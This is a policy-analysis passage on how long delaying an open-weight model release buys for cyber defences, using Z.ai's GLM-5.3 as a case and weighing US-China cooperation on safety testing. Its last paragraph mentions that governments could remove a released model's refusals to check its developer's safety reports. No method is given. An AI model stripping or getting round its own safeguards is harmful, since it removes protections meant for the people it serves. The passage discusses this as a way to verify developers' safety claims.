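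How much time a delayed release gives defences depends on how soon another developer would publish an equally capable model. If a developer delays by *d* months and the next would publish after *m* months, defences gain whichever is shorter, *d* or *m*. They gain almost no time if the model merely matches what people can already download, because *m* is then close to zero. For the first open model at a new level, *m* may be several months. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, no other open model came close to it at writing exploits, so a three-month delay might have given defences most of those three months. The leading developer, which in August 2026 was Chinese, can therefore do a good deal alone.

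American rules don't apply directly to developers in other countries, which is why Amodei says testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because a pandemic would threaten China too. Cooperation on preventing computer attacks is less promising, since the American and Chinese governments both carry them out and may value the tools.

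An agreement on open models would be easier to police in one respect than one on closed or military systems, because any government could download the published weights, remove the model's refusals and check whether the developer had reported its safety tests honestly. Governments would discover cheating within weeks, which is too late to contain that model but early enough to put pressure on whoever releases the next one.
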